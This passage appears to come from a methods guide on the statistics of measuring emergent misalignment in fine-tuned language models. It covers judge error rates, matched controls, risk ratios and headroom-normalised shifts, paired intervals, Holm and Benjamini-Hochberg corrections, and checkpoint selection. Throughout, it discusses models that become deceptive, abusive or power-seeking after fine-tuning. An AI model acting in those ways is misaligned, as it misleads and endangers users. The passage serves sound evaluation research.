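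That estimate depends almost entirely on a single answer. The Wilson interval for 1 out of 24 is 0.7% to 20%, or 6 to 157 missed answers among the 776. If the laboratory had checked only the flagged answers, it would have learned nothing about the missed ones. To show that fewer than 1% of the unflagged answers are misaligned, it would have to check about 300 of them and find none misaligned.

Precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly misaligned, also depends on how common misaligned answers are in the audited sample. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.930 in a sample where 15% of the answers were misaligned. At a true rate of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 44%. Simple agreement with human raters is even less informative, since a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them 97% of the time if 3% of the answers were misaligned.

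Domingues and colleagues had one person label 425 answers, chosen to include many refusals, incoherent answers and cases where two earlier judges had disagreed. Each labelled refusal represented 62 answers, and each labelled answer that both earlier judges had considered clearly aligned represented 922. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For Llama-3.1-70B, kappa was 0.740 when every labelled answer counted equally and 0.585 when each was weighted by the number of answers it represented.

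Reweighting lowered the agreement for all nine judge configurations tested, slightly for some and substantially for others, although it gives less weight to difficult cases and so would be expected to raise agreement. The reweighted figures are very noisy, because the unequal weights mean that the roughly 185 labelled answers in this comparison give only about as much information as 35 equally weighted ones. A few disagreements on heavily weighted answers could therefore have had a large effect. The reweighted figures also leave out a further quarter of the answers, which belonged to a group that was never sampled.

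They used the unweighted figures to choose their judges, which is reasonable because judges differ on the difficult cases. Those figures would be a poor basis for correcting a misaligned-response rate.

Human labels are still needed even with two judges. Across the eight behaviours, the judges' average kappa with each other was 0.80, but on a separate set of test answers, their average kappa with the human labels was only about 0.6. The judges probably share some mistakes, which averaging their results can't remove. On deception, agreement with the human labels was only 0.44 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. These estimates are rough because each behaviour had only 14 to 32 labelled test answers. Still, a few hundred more human labels for deception would help more than another judge in estimating how much deception rises after fine-tuning.

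## Comparisons with control models, and absolute versus relative effect sizes

The hypothetical laboratory still has no baseline for its 3% rate. Even if the judge made no mistakes, the 24 misaligned answers out of 800 could mean that fine-tuning changed the model or that the model always behaved this way. Suppose the laboratory asks the original model the same eight questions 100 times each, and 4 of the 800 answers are misaligned. The rate has then risen from 0.5% to 3%, which is a sixfold increase, or 2.5 percentage points. The laboratory doesn't yet know whether the content of its training data caused the increase.

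### What each comparison rules out

The easiest comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, because it needs no extra training. This comparison can show that the misaligned answers are new, but not which part of the fine-tuning produced them, since training on almost anything can disturb a model's earlier safety training.

A matched control is a model fine-tuned in the same way on comparable data without the suspect content. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained one control on secure code. It showed no misalignment in any of their evaluations, so they concluded that the security flaws were necessary for the effect. Another control was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it. This model showed no misalignment in their main evaluations either, so insecure code alone was not sufficient. They also fine-tuned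 GPT-4o to accept harmful requests. This jailbroken model behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which is evidence against the idea that training on insecure code had only made the model less likely to refuse.

Each comparison removes one explanation, provided that the comparison model's rate is clearly lower.

| Comparison model | Explanation it can rule out | What remains possible |
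|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | It always gave such answers | Any fine-tuning would have done this |
| Matched control | Training on this subject and format was enough | The datasets differ in something else, such as answer length |
| Same content, innocent purpose | The content was enough without the implied intent | The changed requests had some other effect |
| Model trained to accept harmful requests | Fine-tuning only removed refusals | The two models differ in how much they changed |
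| Harmless but unusual data | Any unfamiliar data would have done this | Other harmless data would have had a larger effect |

These results may not hold for other models. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier, the educational version of the insecure code led to more misaligned answers than the plain version.

Domingues and colleagues matched their controls more closely. For 12 of their 13 datasets, the control used the same training prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the largest possible rise in misalignment, the average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. On tests of general ability, the harmful fine-tunes lost 1.4 percentage points and the controls gained 0.1, a gap that seems too small to explain the difference in behaviour. The only control model that shifted by more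 than 0.09 was Ministral trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. Secure code was the one control dataset without matching prompts.

### Harmless data that produces a few percent

Some harmless datasets also make models give misaligned answers. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) reports the effect in several models trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) reports it in a GPT model fine-tuned on harmless answers with a scatological theme.

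Gupta and colleagues repeated both experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 16, or about 940 training steps, 5.88% of the coherent answers were misaligned. After three passes through 200 examples, or about 38 steps, the rate was still 4.52%, about three quarters as high.

They note that these rates are similar to some that other groups reported for harmful data, such as 4.01% for Qwen after fine-tuning on insecure code and less than 10% for small Llama and Gemma models after bad advice about extreme sports. Other harmful datasets have much larger effects. Haseeb and Tahir asked their small Qwen models 168 questions from outside the training domain, eight times each. The misaligned-response rates were 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

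A rate of 4 or 5% after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that the harm in the data mattered, while a rate of 30% is harder to attribute to unfamiliar data alone. But both comparisons mix different models, questions and judges. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on harmful data and the other on unusual harmless data, then ask both copies and the original model the same questions.

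The interpretation of a harmless fine-tune's rate also depends on why the rate rose. If any unfamiliar data weakens safety training a little, the 4.52% is a baseline, and only the part of a harmful model's rate above it can be due to the harmful content. But Woodruff varied the kind of preference in the data and concluded that unpopularity itself caused the misalignment. If that is right, a taste for unpopular art may push the model towards a more contrary character, and the harmless fine-tune is another example of the effect under study, so subtracting its rate would remove part of that effect. Gupta and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish between eroded safety training, lost ability and a new persona.

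### Controls that differ in more than their content

Two datasets of the same size can change a model by very different amounts. Bostock later trained a control on non-scatological answers, which did not cause the same level of misalignment. But the training loss started at about 6 for the scatological data and about 3 for the control, and both ended near 1. The scatological model had more to learn, which may explain part of the difference in misalignment. Reporting the loss at the start and end of both runs would at least make such a mismatch visible.

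Answer length can matter too, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found by accident in *An Emergent Mirage*. To test whether a misaligned model can be repaired and then misaligned again, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe and risky datasets contained answers to the same 6,000 questions. During training, they repeatedly asked the model the usual eight questions, 50 times each.

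Most of the apparent rapid recovery after training on safe advice disappeared when the safe and risky answers were made similar in length. In the first experiment, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The misaligned-response rate dropped after only 40 safe examples and stayed low when the model was trained on risky advice again. With similar lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again. The trends were similar with medical advice.

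The two datasets had matching questions and differed in the quality of the advice, so the original experiment would have seemed well controlled. Longer answers give the model more text to learn from per example, which may be part of the explanation. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, though they don't deny that it exists. Their evidence is limited to one base model and only eight questions. Still, good answers written to replace bad ones should also match their length, format and tone.

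The style of the training data can mislead the judge as well as change the model. Under the usual instructions, the judge had marked some answers from the Georgia Tech students' models as misaligned because they imitated the training data, such as replies written as database queries. In January 2026 the students reported that describing the training data to the judge, and telling it to look for a change of personality instead, removed many of these cases and lowered all the misalignment rates.

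A judge that knows about the training data can excuse real misalignment as style. If a model trained on reckless financial advice tells a bored user to gamble away their savings, the judge might dismiss this as imitation, although the question had nothing to do with money. A control model trained on data in the same style is a useful check on the judge's instructions. If a model trained on cheerful fiction gets the same rate of misaligned responses as one trained on cruel fiction, the style is probably responsible. The judge can score both models without knowing which is which.

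### Four ways to express the same change

Here $r_1$ is the rate after fine-tuning and $r_0$ is the comparison rate. The table gives four common measures for the laboratory's rates of 3% and 0.5%.

| Measure | Formula | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | $r_1 - r_0$ | 2.5 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | $\dfrac{r_1}{r_0}$ | 6.0 |
| Odds ratio | $\dfrac{r_1/(1-r_1)}{r_0/(1-r_0)}$ | 6.2 |
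| Headroom-normalised shift | $\dfrac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}$ | 0.025, or 2.5% |

The risk difference is an absolute measure. Out of every 1,000 answers, 25 more are misaligned than before.

The risk ratio is a relative measure, so it can make a small absolute change look large. An increase from 0.5% to 3% has the same ratio as an increase from 10% to 60%.

The odds ratio compares the number of misaligned answers per harmless answer, which is 24 to 776 after fine-tuning and 4 to 796 before. Logistic regression gives its results in this form. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when both rates are low, but the two can be very different when the rates are high, so an odds ratio of 6 doesn't then mean "six times as likely".

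The headroom-normalised shift is the rise in the misalignment rate divided by the largest possible rise. It also equals one minus the risk ratio for harmless answers, here $1 - 0.97/0.995$. If fine-tuning never makes a misaligned answer harmless, the shift is the share of otherwise harmless answers that it makes misaligned. At low baselines the shift is almost equal to the risk difference, because the largest possible rise is close to 1.

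For a matched control with rate $r_c$ that started from the same model, the original model's rate cancels out of the comparison:

$$(r_1 - r_0) - (r_c - r_0) = r_1 - r_c$$

The laboratory can therefore estimate the effect of its harmful content by comparing the fine-tuned model directly with the control. It needs the original model's rate to find out whether the control changed as well.

### When the baseline is close to zero

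The laboratory's baseline rate is based on only four misaligned answers. If there had been two or six by chance, the risk ratio would have been 12 or 4, while the risk difference would have stayed between 2.25 and 2.75 percentage points.

The intervals reflect this. For independent answers, the 95% interval for the risk difference is about 1.2 to 3.8 points. Analysts usually calculate the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error depends on the two counts of misaligned answers, $k_1$ and $k_0$, out of $N$ answers each:

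$$\text{SE}(\log \text{RR}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1} - \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{k_0} - \frac{1}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{4} - \frac{2}{800}} \approx 0.54$$

The interval runs from $6/e^{1.05}$ to $6 \times e^{1.05}$, or about 2 to 17. The baseline's $1/4$ contributes six times as much to the variance as the fine-tuned model's $1/24$, so sampling more answers from the fine-tuned model would barely narrow the interval.

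With no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, the ratio is 24 divided by 0, which is infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to every count, which gives a ratio of 49, but adding a whole answer gives 25. We learn little about the model from either ratio, because the result depends on the constant the analyst chose. A lower limit is more informative. If the two models had the same rate, each of the 24 misaligned answers would be equally likely to come from either model. By the same reasoning, if the ratio were below about 6, all 24 would come from the fine-tuned model less than 2.5% of the time. The laboratory could then report a ratio of "at least six", with a risk difference of 3 points.

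The choice of comparison model also affects the ratio more than the difference. Kaczér and colleagues found that the rate of misaligned responses after fine-tuning on insecure code was 50 times the rate before fine-tuning, but only 3 times the rate after fine-tuning on secure code. The risk differences were 3.9 and 2.7 percentage points.

Comparing probabilities avoids counts of zero. Haseeb and Tahir took fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. This measure resembles the logarithm of an odds ratio, and it can be calculated even if the model would almost never write either answer. In a validation set of ten pairs, nine shifted towards the misaligned answer in each of their three models. The average shift was almost identical across the models (0.290, 0.296 and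 0.290), although the finance model's misaligned-response rate was more than seven percentage points higher than the other two. Another limitation is that the fixed answers came from the medical model. The measure can detect a change that sampling would miss, but it doesn't measure how often users would see bad answers.

### When the baseline is already high

Domingues and colleagues use the headroom-normalised shift because their eight behaviours start from very different rates. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B gave deceptive answers to 46.0% of the deception items and Gemma-4-31B to 70.3%. The table shows the average rise over the 13 datasets. The ratios are approximate because they are calculated from these averages.

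| Model and behaviour | Before | Rise (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, deception | 46.0% | 23.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B, deception | 70.3% | 12.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.425 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, abusive content | 0.5% | 30.9 | 63 | 91 | 0.311 |

Llama's deception rate rose by almost twice as many points as Gemma's, but the headroom-normalised shifts are nearly equal. Gemma's rate had only 29.7 points left to rise, and it rose by about the same fraction of its headroom as Llama's did. Llama's rate of abusive answers rose by more points than its deception rate, but the headroom-normalised shift is smaller for abusive answers. A risk ratio would make the change in abusive answers look about 40 times as large as the change in deception.

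The headroom-normalised shift makes sense if fine-tuning has a similar chance of spoiling each otherwise harmless answer. It could poorly describe a model that was already deceptive on the easy items and is harder to shift on the rest. Domingues and colleagues warn readers not to take the deception shifts as rises from near zero. Dividing by a small headroom also magnifies noise. For Gemma's deception score, it multiplies any error in the measured rise by $1/0.297$, or about 3.4.

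Falls are harder to interpret because their size can be much larger than 1, the maximum for a rise. If Gemma had stopped deceiving altogether, its shift would have been $-0.703/0.297$, or about −2.4. A few large falls from high baselines can therefore outweigh several moderate rises in an average.

On deception, the harmful datasets caused an average shift of 0.429 and the matched controls caused one of −0.114. The gap of 0.543 is the largest for any of the eight behaviours, and about a fifth of it comes from the controls becoming more honest, possibly because training on good answers taught the models to be more accurate. The shift of 0.429 measures how much worse the harmful data made the models, while the gap measures how much difference it makes whether the training answers are bad or good.

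Publishing both raw rates lets readers work out whichever measure they prefer. Domingues and colleagues do this in an appendix.

### Intervals for the difference between paired prompts

The two models answer the same eight questions, so the laboratory can compare them one question at a time. Only the questions are paired, because the 37th answer from one model has no natural partner among the other model's answers. Suppose the misaligned answers, out of 100 per question, are distributed like this:

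| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

The average difference is 2.5 points. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 1.93 points, so the standard error is $1.93/\sqrt 8 = 0.68$. With the t multiplier of 2.36 for eight questions, the interval is 0.9 to 4.1 points. It accounts for variation in the questions as well as the answers.

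If the laboratory treated the two sets of questions as unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 0.96. Pairing lowers it through the covariance between the two models' rates:

$$\text{Var}(\hat r_1 - \hat r_0) = \text{Var}(\hat r_1) + \text{Var}(\hat r_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat r_1, \hat r_0)$$

In this example the covariance term halves the variance. The term would be zero if the two models' rates of misaligned answers were uncorrelated across questions. Pairing can't make a result reliable if it depends on a single question. If the gender-roles question had produced all 24 misaligned answers after fine-tuning and all four before, the average difference would still be 2.5 points, but its standard error would also be 2.5 and the interval would run from −3.4 to 8.4.

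Many readers instead compare the two models' separate intervals and conclude that the models don't differ if the intervals overlap. With the same t multiplier, the fine-tuned model's interval in the table is 0.8% to 5.2%, and the original model's is −0.1% to 1.1%. These intervals overlap between 0.8% and 1.1%, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The overlap rule is generally too strict. Suppose two independent estimates have the same standard error $s$. Their 95% intervals separate only if the estimates differ by more than $2 \times 1.96\,s = 3.92\,s$. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2\,s$, so a difference of $2.77\,s$ is significant at the 5% level. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level, and positive covariance between the estimates makes the rule even stricter. In these cases, separate intervals are good evidence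 of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show that two models are the same.

Domingues and colleagues used this rule when they called the two Gemma-3 models tied, which is probably right. The gap of 0.003 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.0045 if the estimates are independent, though it could be significant if the two models' scores rise and fall together very closely across items. Bootstrapping the difference would show whether it is. They did this elsewhere in the paper to compare two possible judges on 184 shared answers, and found a difference in agreement with human labels of 0.057, with an interval of −0.050 to 0.166. Their intervals for the shifts already include the benefit of pairing, because they resample the same items for the original and fine-tuned models.

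A paired interval still treats the two trained models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

### From a rate to a number of incidents

A small rate can mean many incidents if a model has many users. If the laboratory's model answered a million questions a day, a rate of 3% would mean 30,000 misaligned answers a day, compared with 5,000 before fine-tuning. The Wilson interval of 2.0% to 4.4% corresponds to between 20,000 and 44,000 misaligned answers a day. If the answers were independent, someone who asked 50 questions would have a 78% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer, up from 22% before fine-tuning.

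The number of extra incidents depends on the risk difference. At a million responses a day, a behaviour that rises from 1 in a million to 50 in a million has a risk ratio of 50 and adds 49 incidents a day, while one that rises from 10% to 12% has a risk ratio of only 1.2 but adds 20,000.

Multiplying the misalignment rate by the number of requests works if the test questions resemble what users ask, but the usual eight questions don't. If only one request in 1,000 resembled them, and the model behaved perfectly otherwise, a million daily requests would produce about 30 misaligned answers instead of 30,000. If the gender-roles question caused the whole 3%, the number would depend almost entirely on how many people ask about gender roles. The estimate of 78% would also be wrong, because most users would never see a misaligned answer and a few would see several.

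Even if none of the 800 answers had been misaligned, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of almost 4,000 misaligned answers a day on questions like these. Longer conversations or a system prompt added by the company could also raise or lower the rate.

The number of judge errors also grows with the number of answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless answers, like the one Liu and colleagues audited, would report about 11,000 incidents a day from a model that gave a million answers a day, all harmless. Incidents also differ in seriousness. A rude remark and advice to take an overdose can both score below 30, so a company would learn more from reading a few hundred flagged answers and counting how many could hurt somebody.

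## Searches across many traits, models and checkpoints

The invented laboratory's rate of 3% doesn't show which of the model's traits changed. To find out, the laboratory might score the model and a control for 20 traits, such as deceit, hostility and flattery, and test each difference at the 5% level. Even if fine-tuning changed none of these traits, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

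$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

If the laboratory then publishes only the result for deceit, with a p-value of 0.03, readers can't know that it also tested 19 other traits. The same arithmetic applies to searches across models. Domingues and colleagues measured up to 832 shifts, covering eight behaviours in each of 104 fine-tuned models. Testing each shift at the 5% level would give about 40 false findings if no model had changed.

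### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose the laboratory tests eight traits and gets the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. The other columns show the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections.

| Trait | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Flattery | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
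| Hostility | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Power-seeking | 0.028 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Recklessness | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Prejudice | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Boastfulness | 0.38 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Gloominess | 0.81 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without any correction, six traits would count as changed.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests the threshold becomes 0.625%, and only deceit passes. The chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the eight tests together have at most a 5% chance of producing any false finding, however the tests are related.

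Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer traits. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. Deceit and flattery pass, and hostility fails. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose three of the eight traits are unchanged. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all three are still untested, so the limit is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

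The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings declared. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/8$, finds the largest $k$ that passes, and counts that trait and every trait above it in the table as findings. Recklessness passes, so power-seeking counts too, even though its own p-value is above its limit. If no trait had changed, about $8 \times 0.030 = 0.24$ traits would have p-values of 0.030 or less. Five traits do, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Including prejudice would raise it to 0.36/6, or 6%. The procedure controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively correlated.

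Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of traits to investigate further, where one false lead among several real ones does little harm. Holm is the better choice if the laboratory wants to announce that its model has become deceitful. The 5% false discovery rate is an average over the whole list, so the risk can differ between traits, and recklessness is more likely to be a false finding than deceit.

Schreiber and Goldstein applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to their 23 combinations of model and seed. They report that the number with significant misalignment fell from seven to six, or to five when they counted misaligned completions instead of averaging scores. The drop to six doesn't match their printed p-values. Six of the seven p-values are below 0.001, and the seventh is 0.010, which is under its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of $0.05 \times 7/23 = 0.015$, so the procedure should have kept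 it. Holm or Bonferroni would have removed it. Under any of these corrections, the same two models still show misalignment with both seeds.

### What the correction costs

With 20 traits, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and the observed difference has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. The power calculation used earlier then gives

$$n = \frac{(3.02+0.84)^2 \times 0.039}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}460$$

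independent answers per model to tell 1% from 3%, up from about 770. If the laboratory kept to 770, its chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to about 41%. The cost rises slowly after that, and 100 traits would need about 1,820 answers per model for each trait.

A sign-flip test on eight questions can't give a p-value below 0.008, so it can't meet a limit of 0.0025. The laboratory would need at least ten questions per trait. For the same reason, it would need at least ten pairs of suspect and control runs to support a claim about the training recipe.

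Scanning all the traits and then separately testing the most promising ones often needs fewer answers than fully testing every trait. Suppose each trait needs its own questions, and exactly one of the 20 traits has risen from 1% to 3%. Testing all 20 with 1,460 answers each takes 29,200 answers per model. The laboratory could instead collect 400 answers for each trait, then test only the three traits with the largest increases on about 1,020 new answers each, correcting for three tests. That takes about 11,100 answers per model. The trait that changed would be among the top three roughly nine times in ten, so the overall chance of detecting the change would be about 70%, compared with 80% for the full search.

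### Traits that move together

If a judge scores the same answers for every trait, the 20 tests are not independent. An answer that recommends fraud might score badly for deceit, greed and recklessness. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false finding would fall from 64% to about 42%, but the expected number of false findings would still be one. When there were any false findings, there would be 2.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for independent tests. A few odd answers or one unusual training run can shift several traits together, so a joint shift is weaker evidence of a change in character than it may appear.

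Bonferroni remains valid for correlated traits but is stricter than necessary. A permutation test on the largest shift accounts for the correlation. As in the sign-flip test, the laboratory swaps the two models' labels at random for each question, but it applies the same swap to all 20 traits and records the largest standardised shift among them. Several thousand repetitions give the distribution of the largest shift when the labels make no difference. A trait counts as changed if its observed standardised shift is in the top 5% of that distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 2.91 standard errors instead of 3.02, and the required sample would fall from 1,460 to about 1,370 answers. The sample would shrink substantially only if the correlation were much stronger.

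The permutation test is also useful when there are few questions. It tests the largest shift directly at the 5% level, so if all the traits share eight questions, the smallest p-value it can give, 0.008, is low enough to pass.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to confidence intervals. It compares several models, each tuned with several search budgets, on the same benchmark. Each bootstrap repetition gives every item a random weight, uses that weight for all models and budgets, and records the largest error. The intervals built from these maxima are wide enough to cover all the comparisons at once.

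### The noise in the largest of eight behaviours

In EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, the largest difference on any one of the eight behaviours can be much larger than the average shift even when the model hasn't changed. The benchmark's measurement floor is the typical difference between random resamples of the evaluation items for one fine-tuned model. This floor is 0.009 for the average shift but 0.07, nearly eight times as much, for the largest difference.

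The ratio is about what we would expect if the measurements of the eight behaviours were independent and equally noisy. Averaging them would divide the noise by $\sqrt 8$, while taking the largest of the eight differences would pick out the result most affected by noise. The typical largest difference would then be about seven times the typical difference in the average.

Domingues and colleagues used the right noise floor for each comparison. Among pairs of models with similar rates on the usual eight questions, the median largest difference on any behaviour was 0.28, four times the floor of 0.07, so the differences are probably real. Using the other floor, 0.009, would have made the median look 31 times as large as the noise. Both floors would be higher if they included variation between training runs.

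### Why the largest shift is too large

Luck inflates the largest measured shift, as it does the rate on questions chosen for their results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the same problem in a different setting, where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Let the true shifts have standard deviation $s$ across traits, and let each measurement have standard error $e$. The measured shifts then have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and the largest of $K$ overstates its true value on average by

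$$\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\;\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and about 1.87 for 20.

Suppose the laboratory's 20 traits have an average shift of 0.5 points, and $s$ and $e$ are both one point. The largest measured shift will be about $0.5 + 1.41 \times 1.87 = 3.1$ points, but the true shift of that trait will average only 1.8. Collecting four times as many answers would halve $e$ and cut the overstatement from 1.3 points to 0.4. If the traits don't differ at all and $e$ is one point, the largest measured shift will still be about 1.9 points above the average.

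Shrinkage, as in the hierarchical models described earlier, removes this bias on average. The laboratory estimates $s^2$ by subtracting $e^2$ from the variance of the 20 measured shifts, then moves each shift a fraction $e^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the way to their average, here one half. The method assumes the true shifts follow a bell curve. If one trait changed a lot and the other 19 didn't change, shrinkage would pull the real change too far towards zero. If the shifts share a control, an error in its score affects them all equally, so shrinking them towards one another can't remove it.

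Hu and Tang tested the formula in loops that also scored each new version of the instructions on 600 other items. With 16 items for selection, the winner's true advantage over the other versions was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. After shrinkage, the winners' average estimated advantage was within 0.6 points of the true average, compared with 5.0 points before. In a pre-registered study, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on the other items by 13 to 20 points after selection on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points after selection on 256. These results measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to misaligned-response rates, but the selection problem is the same.

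The simplest remedy is to measure the winning trait again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the new test has to be large enough to be informative on its own.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built such a check into a scan in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the original and altered models and proposes a difference between them. A second model uses that description to score answers to unused prompts, without knowing which model wrote them. All answers to a prompt stay on the same side of the split, which keeps near-copies out of the test. The researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure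 at 5% to the results.

One scan covered 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. A model trained on another model's reasoning showed differences in about 108 groups. A model trained to forget Harry Potter showed none, although it did show differences in about 10 of 50 groups of sentence-completion prompts. The scan therefore doesn't always find differences, and a null result depends on the prompts used.

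The method would probably miss the laboratory's 3% rate of misaligned answers. It scores each difference by the chance that the second model ranks a random answer from the altered model above one from the original, so guessing would score 50%. If 3% of answers were blatantly misaligned and the rest were indistinguishable, even a perfect scorer would reach only $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.5 = 51.5\%$. The weakest differences that passed the test scored about 57%. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

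New prompts still test the same trained model, so a claim about the fine-tuning recipe also needs new training runs, each with its own control.

### Choices made after seeing the results

A laboratory can run many comparisons without noticing. It might try two judges, then two alignment cutoffs, then drop a confusing question, then train a second seed because the first looked odd. If it reports only the clearest result, its p-value is the smallest of many. Different ways of scoring the same answers produce highly correlated tests, so they inflate false findings less than the same number of new experiments would. Tests on new seeds are closer to independent. Training three pairs of suspect and control models and reporting only the best pair raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to 14%.

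Scoring choices can change a result substantially. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh also compared two methods of compressing a model, using five random draws of calibration data. In five of eight comparisons, the draw alone could change which method did better.

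A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison made, including those left out of the paper. The case study for the *evalci* library ranked nine models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Readers of a leaderboard may compare any two models, so the correction covered all 36 pairs, not just the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

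Pre-registration limits these choices by fixing them in writing before anyone sees the answers. A useful plan for a misalignment study would specify the questions, the judge, both cutoffs, the number of seeds, the main comparison and the set of tests to correct together. Liu and colleagues fixed some of these choices in advance in their study of harmful examples in prompts. For a test on new questions, they decided which items to exclude before generating any answers. They then used a public formula to pick five questions from each of seven trait sets, so nobody could choose the ones that gave the strongest effect. They also froze four prompt templates and applied Holm's correction within declared groups of comparisons.

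Groups of tests that are corrected separately can be too narrow. If a study tests 20 traits in four groups of five and corrects only within each group, the chance of at least one false finding is close to $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. Readers need to know how many groups there were to judge whether that is acceptable.

Hu and Tang's work shows the value of a second, pre-registered experiment. In exploratory runs with three seeds, the performance of their self-rewriting models degraded, as an earlier study had reported, but this didn't happen in their pre-registered runs. Several of their other predictions also failed, including that stricter rules for accepting changes would beat keeping the best score. Researchers can still explore their data after pre-registering, as long as they label those findings as exploratory. Singh dated every deviation from the plan and reported which way each decision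 moved the main result, so readers can undo the ones they disagree with.

### Checkpoints that pass because the test is weak

Researchers sometimes search for the absence of a shift. Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment. During each run, they saved about eight checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model) and compared each one with the matching checkpoint of the secure-code model. They called a checkpoint safe if the p-value was 0.05 or higher, and chose the latest safe one. For the seven combinations of model and seed with significant misalignment, the chosen checkpoints had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task. They conclude that misalignment comes from overtraining and is avoidable.

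This rule makes a checkpoint more likely to pass when the sample is small, because a small sample is less likely to show a significant difference. If a checkpoint's true misaligned-response rate is 3% and the control's is 1%, the checkpoint passes about 20% of the time with 770 answers per model and about 70% of the time with 200. Searching several checkpoints increases the risk of passing one that is worse than the control. If the last five all have a rate of 3% and the laboratory tests each with 770 answers, at least one passes $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ of the time. Bonferroni's correction increases the risk further, because a stricter significance threshold lets more checkpoints pass. Correcting for eight checkpoints would raise the 67% to about 96%.

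Some of the published tests may have been too noisy to detect shifts that counted as misalignment in another model. At the end of training with seed 200, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a shift of 2.29 points with a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. If the test at step 36, its latest safe checkpoint, was equally noisy, any shift below about 1.7 points would have passed as safe. Qwen3-235B's final shifts were smaller than that, at 1.02 and 1.21 points, but counted as consistent misalignment.

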